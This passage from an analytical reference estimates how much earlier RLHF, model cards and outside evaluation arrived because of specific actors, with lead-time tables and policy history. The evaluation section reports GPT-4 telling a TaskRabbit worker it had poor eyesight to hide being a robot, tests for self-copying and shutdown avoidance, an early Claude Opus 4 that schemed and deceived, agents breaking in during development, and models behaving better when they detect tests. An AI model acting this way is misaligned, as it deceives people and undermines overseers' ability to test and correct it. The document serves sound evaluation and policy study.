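Microsoft's reaction suggests how long a poor substitute would have lasted. The company shortened Bing's conversations within about ten days of the launch. On 1 March 2023, Mikhail Parakhin, an executive responsible for Bing, said that its new chat modes used models with different fine-tuning and RLHF. This fits Habryka's prediction but doesn't settle the bet, because Microsoft changed several things at once. Microsoft could also turn to OpenAI for help, and a company without that help would have needed many months rather than three weeks.

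### An estimate for each milestone

The lead times in this table are this reference's own estimates, not figures from any source.

| Milestone | Actual date | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method with deep neural networks | June 2017 | 3 months | 1 year | 2.5 years |
| Use on a general language model | September 2019 | none | 8 months | 2 years |
| Summaries that people prefer to human ones | September 2020 | 6 months | 1.5 years | 3 years |
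| Instruction-following assistant, published | January 2022 | none | 1 year | 2.5 years |
| Assistant in wide public use | November 2022 | 3 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Use by most leading developers | End of 2023 | none | 9 months | 1.5 years |

The low figures use the broad definition of the safeguard, and the others use the narrow one. Where several rivals were at work, their combined arrival rate is the sum of their individual rates. The project times below are guesses, loosely based on the 27 months OpenAI took to get from the 2017 paper to a language model.

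- For the 2017 method, the low figure treats Deep TAMER as an independent equivalent. The middle figure does not, because its users scored actions instead of comparing them. It assumes that three groups (the TAMER researchers, the COACH researchers and the Europeans working on comparisons) each needed three more years on average. The high figure assumes two groups and five years each.
- For the first general language model, the low figure counts Darmstadt's summaries. The middle figure assumes that the Heidelberg, Darmstadt and dialogue researchers each needed two years to move to a large model. The high figure assumes that only two of them would have tried, and that each needed four years because large models were hard for universities to get.
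- Good summaries required a large model and many paid raters, so only companies count. With two companies the size of Google or Facebook, an average of one year each gives the low figure and three years each gives the middle one. In the high case only one company tries, and it needs three years.
- For the published assistant, the low figure counts LaMDA. The middle figure gives Schulman's team a rate of 0.6 a year and all unconnected developers together a rate of 0.4. The high figure leaves out Schulman's team.
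- For wide public use, all three cases depend on demand. In the low case, a company releases an assistant trained by imitation at about the same time as ChatGPT, and repairs it with highly rated answers within three months. The middle case allows three months for trouble to appear and nine more to build an RLHF system. In the high case, fear of embarrassment delays any such release by a year, and RLHF takes another year.
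- Most leading developers had adopted RLHF by the end of 2023. The middle and high figures for that milestone are a quarter shorter than those for wide public use, on the assumption that a later start would have meant more competition and faster copying. The low figure assumes that training on highly rated answers would have spread just as quickly.

Meta's timing gives a rough check on the nine months in the middle case. The company released Llama 2, an RLHF-trained model, in July 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT. But Meta could work from OpenAI's papers, which a developer in the no-actor world would not have had.

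None of these figures includes a chance of "never". Christiano thought that if people had not adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that a hackier method worked just as well. In that case, losing RLHF would have mattered little. Adding a 5% chance of "never", with a five-year horizon, raises the middle figure for the published assistant from 12 months to about 14.

Leaving out Schulman's team makes a much bigger difference, raising the same figure from 12 months to 30. Interviewing someone on that team about what they were planning in 2020 and 2021 would therefore improve the estimate more than searching for more university papers.

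The published assistant could plausibly have come between zero and two and a half years later, with the middle figures only slightly more likely than the rest. Christiano's view of imitation supports the low column and Habryka's view supports the high one, though even Habryka's evidence does not suggest a delay of ten years.

### The part of the lead that went unused

Christiano's main reason for wanting RLHF early was that other work could build on it. He thought that until someone had tried RLHF, it would be hard to interest people in the problems it would not solve. Once it existed, researchers could look for real cases in which a model misled its raters. Several more ambitious proposals needed the same machinery, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and decomposition, in which people use AI help to break a hard question into easier ones.

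In his exchange with Habryka, Christiano conceded much of this. The argument against his impact that he found most compelling was that most of the follow-up research did not work well with GPT-3 and only seemed to start working with later models. So people could have waited for someone else to do RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods better suited to smaller models. He had expected debate and decomposition to become interesting with models the size of "curie", a smaller version of GPT-3, but was wrong by a factor of about 100. Outside estimates put curie at about 7 billion parameters, so a model 100 times larger would have about 700 billion, four times as many as the largest GPT-3.

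This reduces the value of the lead without changing its length. If follow-on work could not succeed before some date F, the usable part of the lead is T0 minus the later of T1 and F, or zero if that is negative. Suppose the first model strong enough was GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022. On the middle estimate, somebody else would have produced good summaries by March 2022, so none of that 18-month lead was usable. For the published assistant, the middle estimate of the no-actor date is January 2023, so five of the 12 months were usable. On the high estimate for the assistant, 23 of 30 months were usable.

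The date F differed between projects. After the 2020 summaries, Christiano's team began to study simple tasks in which people needed AI help to judge the result, and in 2021 OpenAI published summaries of whole books made this way. So some follow-on work started on time. The early years also gave people practice, which Christiano valued because he believed that even complicated methods become workable through small steps. The team Irving assembled had written tools and learned how to manage human raters long before GPT-4 existed. A group that began in 2022 would have had to do all that first, and the formula leaves out the time this would have taken.

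In 2017, no one knew how large a model would have to be for debate to work. Starting early was a reasonable bet given what Christiano expected at the time, even if a history of what happened has to give it less credit. The lower credit applies only to research. Any effect RLHF had in making ChatGPT less offensive or less dangerous began on the first day of use and did not depend on debate working.

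### How developers train assistants in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, RLHF had become one stage among several in developers' published training recipes. A developer typically trained a model first to imitate good answers, then on preferences, and then with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks, where a computer can check the answers without a human judge. The Chinese company DeepSeek described such a recipe for its R1 model in January 2025, and still used reward models near the end to make the answers helpful and harmless. At the start of 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed RLHF among the methods for building safer models. The largest developers publish few details, so it is hard to say how much of their newest models' behaviour comes from human judgements.

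In December 2022, Anthropic published a method in which an AI system uses written principles to compare answers, replacing many of the human ratings. Christiano wrote that his team had discussed a similar idea early on, that a sufficiently capable model might predict what people would prefer without new data from them. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University introduced direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

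These changes don't affect the lead times, but they limit how long RLHF in its original form was the main way to make an assistant behave. That in turn limits how long any difference in quality between RLHF and a substitute could matter. If most developers eventually settle on simpler training from comparisons, a world that got RLHF a year late may by now be using nearly the same methods as ours.

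A company that started from nothing in 2023 could have had a strong language model do much of the judging, so it would have needed fewer paid raters than OpenAI did in 2019. It might also have discovered that a model can be trained on comparisons without reinforcement learning, although the Stanford researchers derived this from the mathematics of RLHF and might not have found it otherwise. Cheaper ratings alone would have helped a late starter catch up, which makes the two-year delay in the high case for wide public use less likely than a one-year delay.

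## Model cards

The actor here is a group of nine people, most of them at Google, who posted the model card proposal in October 2018 and presented it at a conference in Atlanta the following January. They had many possible rivals, because anyone who has tested an AI model can write a model card, whereas only a few companies could have built an RLHF-trained assistant. Several of those rivals published within months of each other.

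### What the first cards said

One of the two sample cards in the proposal describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. It lists suitable uses, such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures, and lists judging emotions as an unsuitable use. It also gives the program's errors by age and sex. When the program labelled a face as smiling, it was wrong far more often for older men than for other groups. The card notes that the photographs had no labels for skin type, so nobody had checked whether errors varied by skin type, a problem that had embarrassed the makers of face recognition software.

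The other card compares two versions of a program that scores comments for rudeness. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already found. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that a card at launch might have helped the developers catch this sooner.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" said that a card's quality depends on the integrity of whoever fills it in, and that no standard was likely to prevent misleading cards in the near term. It also let developers leave out most details of secret training data. Cards with little detail were therefore a foreseeable result.

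### Five proposals in seven months

Four similar proposals appeared earlier in 2018. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed from the electronics industry, where even a cheap resistor comes with a sheet of test results and operating limits. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) borrowed from food packaging. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed that every collection of text or speech come with a description of the people who produced and labelled it. *FactSheets* (Hind, Mehta and colleagues at IBM, 2018) proposed that suppliers of AI services issue declarations like those that telecommunications firms issue for their products.

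| Proposal | Date | Subject | Links to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | 28 March 2018 | Datasets first, models later | Shares an author with model cards |
| Nutrition label | May 2018 | Datasets | Cites datasheets |
| Data statements | Submitted May 2018, published December | Language datasets | Cites datasheets and the nutrition label |
| FactSheets | August 2018 | Whole AI services | Builds on the three above |
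| Model cards | October 2018 | Trained models | Cites all four |

A citation does not prove that one group got the idea from another. The nutrition label draft cites datasheets, but the datasheets draft mentions that a group at the MIT Media Lab had already announced the label idea. Bender and Friedman counted at least three other groups working in parallel, including one that had designed a label for ranking algorithms. Bender and Friedman based their own proposal on reporting rules in medicine and psychology. These groups look independent of each other, but IBM's paper says that the earlier proposals inspired its work.

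IBM drew on the others, but they all came before the model card proposal, so the FactSheets paper would still have appeared without that proposal. IBM's declaration covers what a service is for, how it performed in tests, whether it treats groups of people fairly, and which tasks it should not do. If the safeguard is any standard document that tells users these things about an AI system, IBM proposed it two months before the model card group did, so the group's lead time for the idea is zero.

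Under a stricter definition, the model card team gets some credit. IBM's sample declarations were for two invented services, whereas the model card proposal reported results for real models, broken down by group. IBM's team and the team that wrote the datasheets draft were both well placed to do the same. The datasheets draft had called for a "datasheet for models" six months before model cards appeared. If each team needed another year on average, the expected wait for the first of them is 1/(2 × 1) years, or six months.

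Timnit Gebru complicates the estimate because she was the first author of the datasheets draft and the last author of the model card proposal. The datasheets draft also thanks Margaret Mitchell, who led the model card work. An analyst who wants to credit Gebru and Mitchell with all their work on AI documentation has to remove their part in datasheets too, and perhaps the IBM paper that datasheets helped to inspire. That leaves two groups, the MIT group and Bender and Friedman, both of which were writing about data. If each would have needed three years on average to get from data to models, the expected wait for the first to do so is 18 months.

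### From a paper to an industry habit

In November 2019, Google published model cards for two image-recognition services that it sold to other companies. That month, OpenAI published one for the largest version of GPT-2 and credited the 2018 proposal. Neither effort was independent of that proposal. Microsoft is a better guide to what would have happened without it, because Microsoft employed several people who had written the datasheets paper and so had its own source for the idea. In 2019 it began publishing "transparency notes" that explained the uses and limits of its AI services.

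Model cards became common through Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A model card there is the README file in a model's folder. Programmers had been writing README files for decades, so many of these files would exist even if nobody had proposed model cards. The proposal added the name and the list of things to put in the file. Hugging Face published a detailed template in December 2022. Mitchell, who had moved there from Google, co-wrote it, so the template also depended on the actor.

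The largest developers went on to write documents much longer than the one or two pages proposed in 2018. OpenAI published a "system card" for its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and one of about 60 pages for GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, was about 120 pages long. System cards deal mostly with dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, and some include the results of outside tests. Their name and general purpose come from model cards, but developers already wrote technical reports about their models and could have put most of the same material there.

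### What the cards leave out

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined every public model on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (43%) had a card. Their text gives 44.2%, which doesn't match these counts. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The table shows how many cards had each section.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
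|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Fewer than half of the models had a card, and only about 7% had one with a limitations section. The share of cards with such a section was falling. Software found the sections by searching for keywords, so it may have missed some limitations under unusual headings. Evaluation sections tended to give one average for the whole test, the practice that the 2018 proposal was meant to end. Most of the few sections on environmental impact came from tools that write them automatically: 542 out of 639 matched a tool's template.

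A Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes, and they averaged almost 600 words, three times the length of an ordinary card. If someone who hadn't built the models could write cards this quickly, the effort of writing hardly explains why most developers left these sections out. Testing a model separately on different groups of people takes much longer, and developers may also prefer not to advertise weaknesses.

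Liang and colleagues used these 42 cards to measure whether documentation affects downloads. They added the cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022, and compared the models' downloads over the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. In the first batch, downloads of the 26 models rose 2.2%, while those of the comparison models rose 2.4%. In the second batch, downloads of the 16 models rose 29% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 48%.

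They suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both batches, and the comparison models had the same holiday. With so few models, chance is at least as good an explanation for the difference. More downloads are also not a safety benefit, since a card that warns hospitals not to use a model for diagnosis works by deterring some users.

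More recent studies covered far fewer cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) rated 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% covered the model's design, its test scores and the computing power it needed. More than 80% omitted interpretability, meaning how a person can understand why the model gives a particular answer. Test scores seem far more common than in 2022, but the 100 cards were selected across types of model, and the raters used different categories. Omitting interpretability is also a weak criticism of the cards, since the 2018 proposal mentioned it only as optional. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared only ten cards with ethical guidelines, and five of those were cards that earlier studies had praised. Neither sample can show whether the average card has improved.

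In 2025, leading developers often published model cards late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and published its card about three weeks later. The card was six pages long, and critics complained that it included little about tests for dangerous abilities. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August, about six weeks later. If users move to a newer model after six months, a card published six weeks late is unavailable for almost a quarter of the time it could have helped them.

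The existence of a card is a poor milestone. Close to half of the models on Hugging Face had a card file in 2022, but only 7% had a card that stated the model's limitations. Half of all models stating their limitations would be a better milestone, but it had not been reached by then, so there was no actual date to subtract from a no-actor date. An analyst who counts files would also credit the model card group with README files that people would have written anyway.

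### Documentation becomes law

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027. Developers must give information to companies that build on their models, and more to the regulator on request, but they don't have to publish most of it. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires public reports. Since 1 January 2026, developers of the most computationally demanding models have had to publish one by the time they release a new model. A delay like Grok 4's would now violate SB 53 if the model were large enough to be covered.

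The European rules would probably have come at the same time without the 2018 proposals. European product law had long required manufacturers to keep a technical file and sign a declaration of conformity, and the AI Act extends that system to AI. Lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT made such models famous, and the Act's overall timetable determined when those duties took effect.

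There is some sign that model cards influenced the content of the AI Act. Under the European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, makers of high-risk systems would have had to report accuracy for specific groups of people, which the model card proposal had emphasised. But the drafters could equally have got this idea from the audit of face-analysis software that prompted much of the work on documentation in 2018. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) matched the duties in a later draft of the Act, such as describing a model's capabilities and limitations, to a reporting format based on model cards. The close match shows that cards are useful for complying with the law, but not that they brought it about.

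California's law draws on model cards more clearly, because it lets a developer comply by including the required information in a "system card or model card". Without cards, the legislature could easily have described the document another way. The law also requires less than the 2018 proposal did, since no developer has to report how well a model works for different groups. Every covered developer must state a model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and the larger ones must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

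### Why a common format takes longer than an idea

More rivals make an idea arrive earlier, because only one group has to publish it. But they can delay a common format, which arrives when most people use the same one. If five developers each chose at random between two formats, all five would pick the same one in 1 case out of 16. With four formats, the chance would be 1 in 256. Real developers copy each other, which makes agreement much more likely, but a company that has trained its staff to fill in one form has little reason to switch to another.

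Documentation for datasets gives some idea of how this might have gone. Datasheets, nutrition labels and data statements all appeared in 2018, and there was still no single format in 2022, when a team at Google added "data cards". For models, one name and one rough outline spread quickly, probably in part because Google and OpenAI both adopted them in 2019. A large host can also set a standard by giving everyone the same template, as Hugging Face did, which limits how long the confusion would have lasted.

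### An estimate for each milestone

| Milestone | Actual date | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal for documenting models | October 2018 | none | 6 months | 1.5 years |
| First public cards from a leading developer | November 2019 | none | 9 months | 1.5 years |
| Detailed template on Hugging Face | December 2022 | 6 months | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |
| Cards or similar reports from most leading developers | End of 2023 | none | 3 months | 1 year |
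| Legal duty to publish, California | January 2026 | none | none | 1 year |

The figures for the proposal follow from the calculations about rival groups. The rest are guesses based on these assumptions:

- For the first public cards, the low figure counts Microsoft's transparency notes. The middle figure requires test results as well, and assumes that Microsoft and IBM each needed another 18 months on average to publish them. The high figure assumes that an 18-month delay to the proposal would have delayed the first cards by just as much.
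- Hugging Face already hosted tens of thousands of README files, so it had a reason to organise them. The low figure assumes that it would have written its own template within six months. The middle figure allows a further year for choosing among competing formats. In the high case, no common format appears until July 2025, when the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI supplied a standard documentation form.
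- In July 2023, leading American developers promised the White House that they would publish reports on the abilities and limits of major new models. The low figure assumes that this promise would have produced the reports on schedule. The middle figure adds three months for designing them from scratch, and the high figure adds a year.
- For California, the high figure assumes that disagreement over what the report should contain would have made the bill miss one annual session of the legislature.

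The template has the longest lead, but its value depends on whether it changed what developers wrote. Liang and colleagues counted cards two months before the template came out, so their figures can't show this. Hugging Face keeps dated versions of its files, so a researcher could measure the share of cards with a limitations section each month before and after December 2022. If that share kept falling after the template appeared, having it 18 months early was worth very little.

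## Third-party evaluation

The actor here is ARC Evals, a small team that Beth Barnes built at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Barnes had also worked at OpenAI. The team tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. It became a separate organisation later that year and renamed itself METR.

Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, so the no-actor date depends on when developers would have let them in, as well as on who was ready to do the testing. It also depends on how the safeguard is defined. A broad definition covers any test of a leading model by outsiders before general release. A narrower one requires that an outside organisation test for dangerous abilities and that the public learn the result.

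### The first outside tests

OpenAI met the broad definition in 2019, when it held back the largest version of GPT-2 for almost nine months and gave four research institutions early access. One of them, the Middlebury Institute, studied whether extremists could use the model to write propaganda. In 2022 OpenAI invited outside experts to look for harmful uses of DALL·E 2, its image generator, and later asked more than 50 experts to do the same for GPT-4. In November 2022, researchers at Stanford University published test scores for 30 language models, including one from Anthropic that the public couldn't yet use.

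ARC Evals tested whether GPT-4 could get money, copy itself to new computers and avoid being shut down. In one exercise, with a researcher relaying messages, the model tried to hire a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model replied that it had poor eyesight. But ARC Evals found the model ineffective at copying itself. The team couldn't retrain GPT-4 for the task and never tested the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI included the results in its system card on 14 March 2023, and METR dates its account of the GPT-4 and Claude tests to 17 March.

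That August, ARC Evals followed with its first full public report, which it called a pilot for the tests that safe development would need. In the academic version, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave 12 tasks to four agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act on a computer. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

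### From one test to a habit

In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. In November, around the summit at Bletchley Park, several developers agreed to let governments test new models, and Britain announced its AI Safety Institute. The institute's first published results, in May 2024, covered five models that were already public. In June Anthropic said that the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. In August the institute's American counterpart signed access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

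By the end of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all having outsiders test at least some major models before launch. If a brief test counts, that is a reasonable date for the second milestone, use by most leading developers.

### What the law will require

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. DLA Piper (2026) finds the Act otherwise very similar to the laws of California and New York, neither of which requires an audit.

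The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act and whether its internal controls work. This differs from testing a model before release, and an auditor could do much of it by reading documents. The Act also requires developers to report how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a developer that used none could apparently comply by reporting that.

The European Union's code of practice comes closer, since it requires independent outside assessors under certain conditions (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). A signatory can skip them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that the code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Signing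 is voluntary, so January 2028 remains the better date for a legal duty, even though that duty is to have an audit.

This date could still change. Anthropic drafted a federal bill that leaked in autumn 2026, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects to how much state law it would have overridden. If Congress passed a similar bill before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin. For this milestone, both the actual date and the no-actor date are therefore forecasts.

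An audit requirement could also have come sooner. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits from January 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. By the definition used here, his veto has a lead time of about minus two years. California passed a law without audits a year later, and Illinois adopted an audit requirement the year after that. One case proves little, but this is roughly what Freitas-Groff expected of rules that legislators can weaken.

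### Who else would have done it

University researchers were already auditing commercial AI. Buolamwini and Gebru tested products after release, without needing anyone's permission, and the Stanford group showed that a university could get access to an unreleased model. But the Stanford tests measured things like accuracy, bias and offensive language. Universities are less suited to testing whether a model can act on its own, which takes programmers, computing power and months of work on a single model. Some university group would probably have done this testing eventually.

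Security firms already had relevant experience, since companies have paid outsiders for decades to try to break into their software. Pattern Labs, a security company founded in 2023 and now called Irregular, later tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Such firms would probably have tested leading models for hacking ability within a year or two of GPT-4, regardless of what ARC Evals did. But the client usually decides who sees a security report, so the public might not have learned the results.

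Insurers were further behind because they set prices from past claims, and in 2023 there were hardly any claims for harm done by language models. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines insurance with testing, launched in 2025. One of its founders had been METR's chief operating officer, so it doesn't count as independent either.

Apollo Research, a London organisation founded in 2023, looks like a stronger rival, but it is at best partly independent of ARC Evals. It tested OpenAI's o1 model for deceptive behaviour before the model came out in 2024. But it started after ARC Evals' work on GPT-4 had become well known, so its founders could already see that a small outside team could get access.

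Government was the main other actor that could have started third-party evaluation. Britain had money, a summit to prepare for and a prime minister who could call the heads of the companies. The British institute's first tests set a latest date for when third-party evaluation would have arrived without ARC Evals, but only if the institute was not following ARC Evals' example and would have tested models on the same schedule anyway.

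### What governments took from ARC Evals

The British government announced a £100 million taskforce in April 2023, about six weeks after the GPT-4 results. Its stated aim was mainly to help Britain build and adopt AI. Within a few months the taskforce turned to testing other developers' models, and it later became the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce's first progress report, in September 2023, named ARC Evals as a partner and mentioned the earlier tests of GPT-4 and Claude. Christiano sat on the taskforce's advisory board, and in April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

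These links show that governments drew on ARC Evals, but not that they needed it. ChatGPT had made ministers nervous, and hundreds of researchers signed public warnings about AI that spring. A government that is worried about a product it cannot judge will naturally ask to test it. The British institute also hired from the AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who had assembled OpenAI's team for applying RLHF to language, joined it from DeepMind. For tests involving biology, chemistry or hacking, the institute could consult government scientists and intelligence staff whose expertise did not come from ARC Evals.

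Christiano's role is weaker evidence of dependence on ARC Evals than it seems. Without the organization, he could still have advised the British government, and Barnes might have built similar tests inside OpenAI or for the taskforce.

Even without ARC Evals, governments would probably have been testing some models before release by the middle of 2024. It is less clear that they would have tested whether a model could act on its own, because few people outside this small circle took the question seriously in early 2023. Interviewing the officials who changed the taskforce's purpose between April and September 2023 would improve the estimate more than listing more rivals, because those officials would know whether the GPT-4 tests influenced them.

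### An estimate for ARC Evals

The lead times below are this reference's own estimates and come from no other source.

| Milestone | Actual date | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test of a leading model before release | March 2023 | none | 11 months | 2 years |
| Usual among leading developers | End of 2024 | none | 6 months | 1.5 years |
| Legal duty to have an audit | January 2028 (expected) | none | none | 1 year |

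For the first milestone, the low figure uses the broad definition, which OpenAI met in 2019. The other two figures use the narrow definition.

The middle figure assumes that government testing would have started anyway. The British test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was announced in June 2024, 15 months after the GPT-4 results, so the lead can't be longer than that. Universities, security firms or groups like Apollo might have started testing sooner. Suppose their combined arrival rate was 0.5 a year, the rate for two groups that each needed four years on average. With no chance of "never" and a horizon of 1.25 years, the capped-average formula then gives (1 − e^(−0.5 × 1.25))/0.5 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months.

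Suppose the government tests depended on the earlier example and, without it, would have begun 18 months later, at the end of 2025. The horizon becomes 2.75 years and the lead rises to about 18 months. If half of the other efforts also depended on ARC Evals, their combined rate falls to 0.25 a year and the lead rises to two years, the high figure in the table.

Doubt about the British government adds about seven months to the estimate, and doubt about everyone else adds six more. Neither makes the lead very long, because either way someone was likely to test a leading model within a few years of ChatGPT. OpenAI could claim credit for the same months as ARC Evals, since it allowed the test.

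The figures for the second milestone are rougher. In the low case, the White House promises produce regular outside testing on schedule. In the middle case, ARC Evals gets six months of credit for working out methods that others could copy. In the high case, the whole 18-month delay in government testing carries over.

ARC Evals probably did little to make the legal duty arrive earlier. Since 2023, New York City has required outside audits of automated hiring tools, and the European Union has required yearly outside audits of the largest online platforms. Illinois legislators could have copied either requirement. The high figure allows for the possibility that, if no evaluators had been operating, opponents could have delayed the bill by one annual session by arguing that nobody was able to do the audits.

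### Access and time

The benefit of having tests a year early depends on what a year of testing achieves, which depends on the terms developers offer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual test, shortly before release, comes too late, since a company's own staff may have been using the model for months. It adds that much of the risk comes from how a company monitors and restricts its models, which testing the model alone doesn't examine, and that a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Apollo hopes to get more access for itself, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the Hugging Face break-in supports its point about timing. The agents broke in during development, when a test of the final version could not have caught them.

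Evaluators often have little time. METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI after that break-in, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first allowed only two. The investigators had so much material that they left most of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' summaries were often wrong or overconfident. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these details come from the investigators.) METR later spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

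More time and access would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training taught a model to behave well or only to do well on such tests. Evaluators are still developing the kind of accepted rules that auditors use to check a company's accounts.

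### Freedom to publish

According to its *Featured Research*, METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Many outside assessments have been less independent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto unfavorable findings.

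Anthropic has let METR publish criticism of its work. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that automated research posed little risk and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it. Among other things, METR criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions. Anthropic has invited METR back, which suggests that it wanted more than praise.

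METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot study of four developers, said that the companies had withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but readers can't check much of the reasoning.

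Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted this drawback. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining what drove the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. The argument is serious because publishing the evidence could increase the risk METR was studying. It also suits Anthropic commercially, as McCandlish more or less admitted, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason influenced the decision.

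### Whether the findings changed anything

There are few public cases in which an outside test changed a release. In the clearest, from 2025, Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived more than other models, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic released a later version instead. But Anthropic's own tests had also shown that the early version was too willing to follow harmful instructions, so the company would probably have fixed much of the problem without Apollo.

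Reviews of risk reports have had a more visible effect on the reports. In its review of a 2025 Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models, METR says that it saw unredacted drafts and asked for further evidence, and that both documents went through several revisions as a result. This may have improved Anthropic's reasoning, but the models covered by the report were already in use.

Two of METR's reviews in 2026 also came late. METR (2026) published its review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, after Anthropic had released the model in February. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this review on 5 November, 113 days later.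 Anthropic may have heard METR's doubts privately before then, but outsiders who wanted to act on them had to wait almost four months.

If outside tests rarely change a release, the 11 months gained in the middle estimate prevented little harm directly. Their value would come mostly from what followed, such as better tests and more people who know how to run them. For example, ARC Evals found no reason to stop the release of GPT-4, and its test mainly produced a testing method.

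### The pledges of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and several similar incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that such oversight is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see.

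Anthropic acted first. By 15 October, six METR employees had company computers, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these. Other evaluators work under stricter terms. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

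Accenture, a consulting firm, is also on Anthropic's list. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, but Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing against this kind of tie.

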